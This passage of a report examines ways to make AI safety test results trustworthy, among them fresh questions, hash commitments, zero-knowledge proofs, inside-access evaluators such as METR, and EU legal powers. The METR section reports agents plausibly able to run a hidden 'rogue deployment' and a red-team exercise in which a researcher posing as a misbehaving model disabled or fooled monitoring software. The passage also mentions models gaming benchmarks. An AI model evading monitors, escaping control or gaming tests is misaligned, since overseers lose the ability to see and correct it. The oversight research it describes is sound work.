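The drawback of changing the questions is that scores from different months are hard to compare. If model A scored 70% in March and model B scored 74% in June, B may be better or June's questions may have been easier. Running A on June's questions would help to show which, but this isn't possible if A's developer has withdrawn the model.

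Another option is to change only some of the questions each time. If a sixth of them change every month, consecutive tests share five-sixths of their questions and are easy to compare. But a developer whose closed model took last month's test has had a chance to record the shared questions. Wohnig and colleagues propose retiring every question after a single round of about a month, and leave the details of a fair scoring system to future work.

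In a proposal from IBM Research, Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) suggest using software to generate new questions during testing, so that a model could have trained on those exact questions only by coincidence. For example, the software could vary the earlier baker question by choosing 10 to 99 trays, 2 to 9 rolls per tray and 10 to 19 rolls sold. That gives 90 × 8 × 10 = 7,200 different questions, and the software can calculate every answer.

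However, all 7,200 questions require the same multiplication and subtraction, so they test only one narrow skill. A developer can also train on unlimited questions of the same type. Rossiello and Subramaniam think the remaining weaknesses of generated tests can be solved, but safety is harder to test than arithmetic. No formula gives the right reply to someone in distress, so a person or an AI judge still has to grade the model's answer. Prompts from a single generator may also share a style that models learn to recognise.

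### Publishing every run

A developer can still test 20 versions of a model and publish only the best score, even if the questions are hidden or fresh. In the earlier example, 20 versions that each refused 95% of harmful requests produced a top score of nearly 97%. If the developer had to publish all 20 scores, readers could average them and get within about half a point of 95%, provided the versions' errors were independent.

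Singh and colleagues asked Chatbot Arena to require that every test result be published. Arena could enforce this rule because every vote passes through its own site. The rule would be harder to enforce for a public question set, because a developer can run the questions on its own computers as often as it likes and outsiders can't count the runs. The rule would also have to define a run, since developers test unfinished models constantly during training. Requiring results only for versions that were serious candidates for release would be more practical, although the developer would then decide which versions were serious.

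Testers can also register a test in advance by publishing a dated plan that names the model version, benchmarks, harness and number of attempts. If a benchmark in the plan is missing from the results, readers can ask why. A public plan would have let sceptics confirm that CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance.

Ganhotra proposes a broader rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would cover how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests impose and how they checked for leaks. It would also include a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. The two scores can differ widely. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the programming questions most and least similar to their training data.

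Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't describe what the benchmark contained or how anyone had vetted it. An audit trail would help readers understand what the score meant, but they would still depend on OpenAI to write it honestly. A detailed public trail can also spoil a test. For example, publishing the unstated requirements of SWE-bench tasks, such as the `edit_only` option, reveals part of the answers.

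### Commitments, step by step

Cryptography can show that nobody changed the questions or the model after seeing the results. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Publishing a file's hash therefore commits someone to the file without revealing it.

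A test between two parties that distrust each other could work like this:

1. The evaluator puts the questions, scoring rule and harness in a file, adds a long random string, and publishes the file's hash. Without the random string, a developer who suspected which questions were in the file could hash its guess and see whether the codes matched.
2. The developer does the same with the model's parameters, its standing instructions and any safety filter.
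3. Once both hashes are public, the evaluator runs the test and publishes a hash of the model's answers.
4. The evaluator publishes the questions, scoring rule, harness and answers, along with the random strings. Anyone can recompute those hashes and score the answers again.
5. The developer shows that its model matches the hash from step 2. If the model is open, anyone can download it and check. If it is closed, an inspector both sides accept could compute the hash on the developer's premises.

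The evaluator can't quietly drop questions that a favoured model failed, and the developer can't present a different model afterwards as the one it committed to. But a hash doesn't show that a file was secret, so the evaluator could have given the developer the questions beforehand. An evaluator could also commit to 20 sets of questions and reveal only the one with the most convenient result. To prevent this, both sides need a public register of commitments and a rule that every commitment must be opened. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, these steps don't prove that the answers came from the model it committed to.

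Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype called PeerBench that uses some of these ideas. Many independent test writers commit to their questions and to the answers they receive from models. A public source of random numbers then selects some questions for release, and other test writers rerun them. Anyone whose results fail this check can lose a deposit.

Random checks catch widespread cheating better than rare cheating. If a test writer has falsified 5% of the answers, a random sample of 50 questions has a 92% chance of including at least one falsified answer (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the writer has falsified 1%, the chance is 39%. A mismatch between the recorded answer and a rerun isn't always proof of fraud, because a model can answer the same question differently the second time.

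A stronger version uses generated questions. The evaluator publishes the generator and the developer commits to a model. After that, a public source of random numbers determines the questions. Nobody could have leaked them, because they didn't exist when the developer committed. However, the developer can practise on the published generator beforehand.

### Proving which model answered

Secure hardware can link an answer to a particular model. The chip hashes the software and parameters loaded into it, runs the model, and signs a statement connecting that hash to the output. A checker can verify the signature with a key from the chip's manufacturer. This adds little computation, but the checker has to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical control of the chip. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips in the lab. In a dispute between governments, the machines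 may belong to the developer under suspicion, and the manufacturer may be based in the rival government's country.

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets a checker confirm mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the private numbers in it, which here are the model's parameters. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) described how to use such proofs for benchmark scores. A developer proves that a model it has cryptographically committed to earned a score, and users can later challenge the deployed service to prove that its replies come from the same model. The paper demonstrated the method on nothing larger than small language models.

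Speed has been the main obstacle. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running a language model normally. In November, researchers from Anthropic and several partner institutions released FlashProve, a much faster prototype. Anthropic suggests in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

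*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one high-end chip. The proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes, and a checker needs about 17 seconds to verify it. Committing to a model takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Overall, the system needs about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

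Generating and checking these proofs is impractical for a popular chatbot but manageable for a test. One chip would take about 80 minutes to generate proofs for the 520 prompts in AdvBench, at 1,024 tokens each. The proofs would fill about 10 gigabytes, and verifying them one after another would take about two and a half hours. A test of three million prompts, the number needed to show a failure rate below one in a million, would take the same chip about 320 days.

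The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick. Meta had entered a customised version of this model on Chatbot Arena. If Arena had required proofs tied to the downloadable version, it would have been clear at once that the ranked model was different.

FlashProve's team proved the protocol's properties in the proof-checking language Lean, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August for a system that can handle 16,000 tokens at a time. An AI agent's work on a long task can easily exceed that limit.

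Even a flawless proof shows only that a particular model gave particular answers to particular questions. A proof that covered only R1's parameters would be equally valid with or without DeepSeek's filter, even though the filter stopped most of the jailbreaks that worked on R1 alone. A proof that a model refused all 520 AdvBench prompts would not show whether it refuses the same requests in less alarming words, and models that did well on AdvBench have mostly failed that test.

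### Evaluators with inside access

Some evidence about a model's safety comes from the company's records rather than the model's answers. These records can show how the company trained the model, how its staff use it and what its monitoring has caught. An outside evaluator can ask to see them.

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information, including how they used those models themselves. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but that the agents couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation.

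METR used benchmarks to estimate what the agents could do. It relied more on real incidents, training incentives and companies' own tests to judge whether the agents would attempt something harmful. For that judgment, it gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave, the type most like the safety tests that developers publish.

Inside access also let METR test a safeguard directly and learn things that no list of harmful requests could have shown. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The researcher had an advantage over a real model, because the monitors can read a model's written reasoning but couldn't read the researcher's notes. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read those notes.

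METR has published conclusions that its hosts may not have liked. In May, METR (2026) wrote that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with weaknesses, including its sample size. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

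Anthropic expanded METR's access in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six METR staff at Anthropic can publish their conclusions without a company veto. However, Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

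METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could speed up its competitors. METR was allowed to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently.

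*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to be a real check, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It also receives free use of models from companies it evaluates. Its critical reviews are evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. But an evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to avoid angering the company. A rival government may also trust an American nonprofit little more than it trusts an American developer.

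Evaluators that hold confidential information are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, at one point trying to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

### Access by law

Government institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI can download open models and test them without permission. For an unreleased or closed model, an evaluator needs either the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

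The EU's AI Act is such a law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can't withdraw the Commission's access when it dislikes the findings, whereas Anthropic could withdraw METR's.

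The European Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn its conclusions without seeing all the evidence. Its powers apply to models on the EU market, so they don't help much with a system that a foreign government or company uses only in its own country.

Legal access also doesn't settle what an evaluator should measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that plans for auditing AI companies are advancing faster than the science. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and they can't easily tell whether training has just taught models to game the benchmarks that companies report. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but that is of little use if the tests are poor.

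### Which remedy addresses which failure

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it leaves | Whom a sceptic must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Contamination from published questions | Recorded questions, hidden errors, shallow generalisation | The evaluator |
| Fresh or generated questions | Memorised answers | Practice on the question type, scores that are hard to compare | The authors of the questions or generator |
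| Registration and publication of every run | Selective disclosure, if someone else controls the test | Uncounted runs on the developer's own computers | Whoever runs the tests |
| Hash commitments | Changes to the questions or model after the results | Early leaks, answers from another model | Whoever keeps the questions secret and runs the model |
| Secure hardware | Answers from another model | Filters or instructions outside the signed statement | The chip maker and whoever holds the chip |
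| Zero-knowledge proofs | Answers from another model | Filters or instructions outside the proof | The authors of the checking software |
| Evaluators with inside access | Omissions from the developer's account | Redacted evidence, access that the company can end | The evaluator |
| Legal powers | Refusal to give access | Confidential evidence, models outside the law's reach | The regulator |
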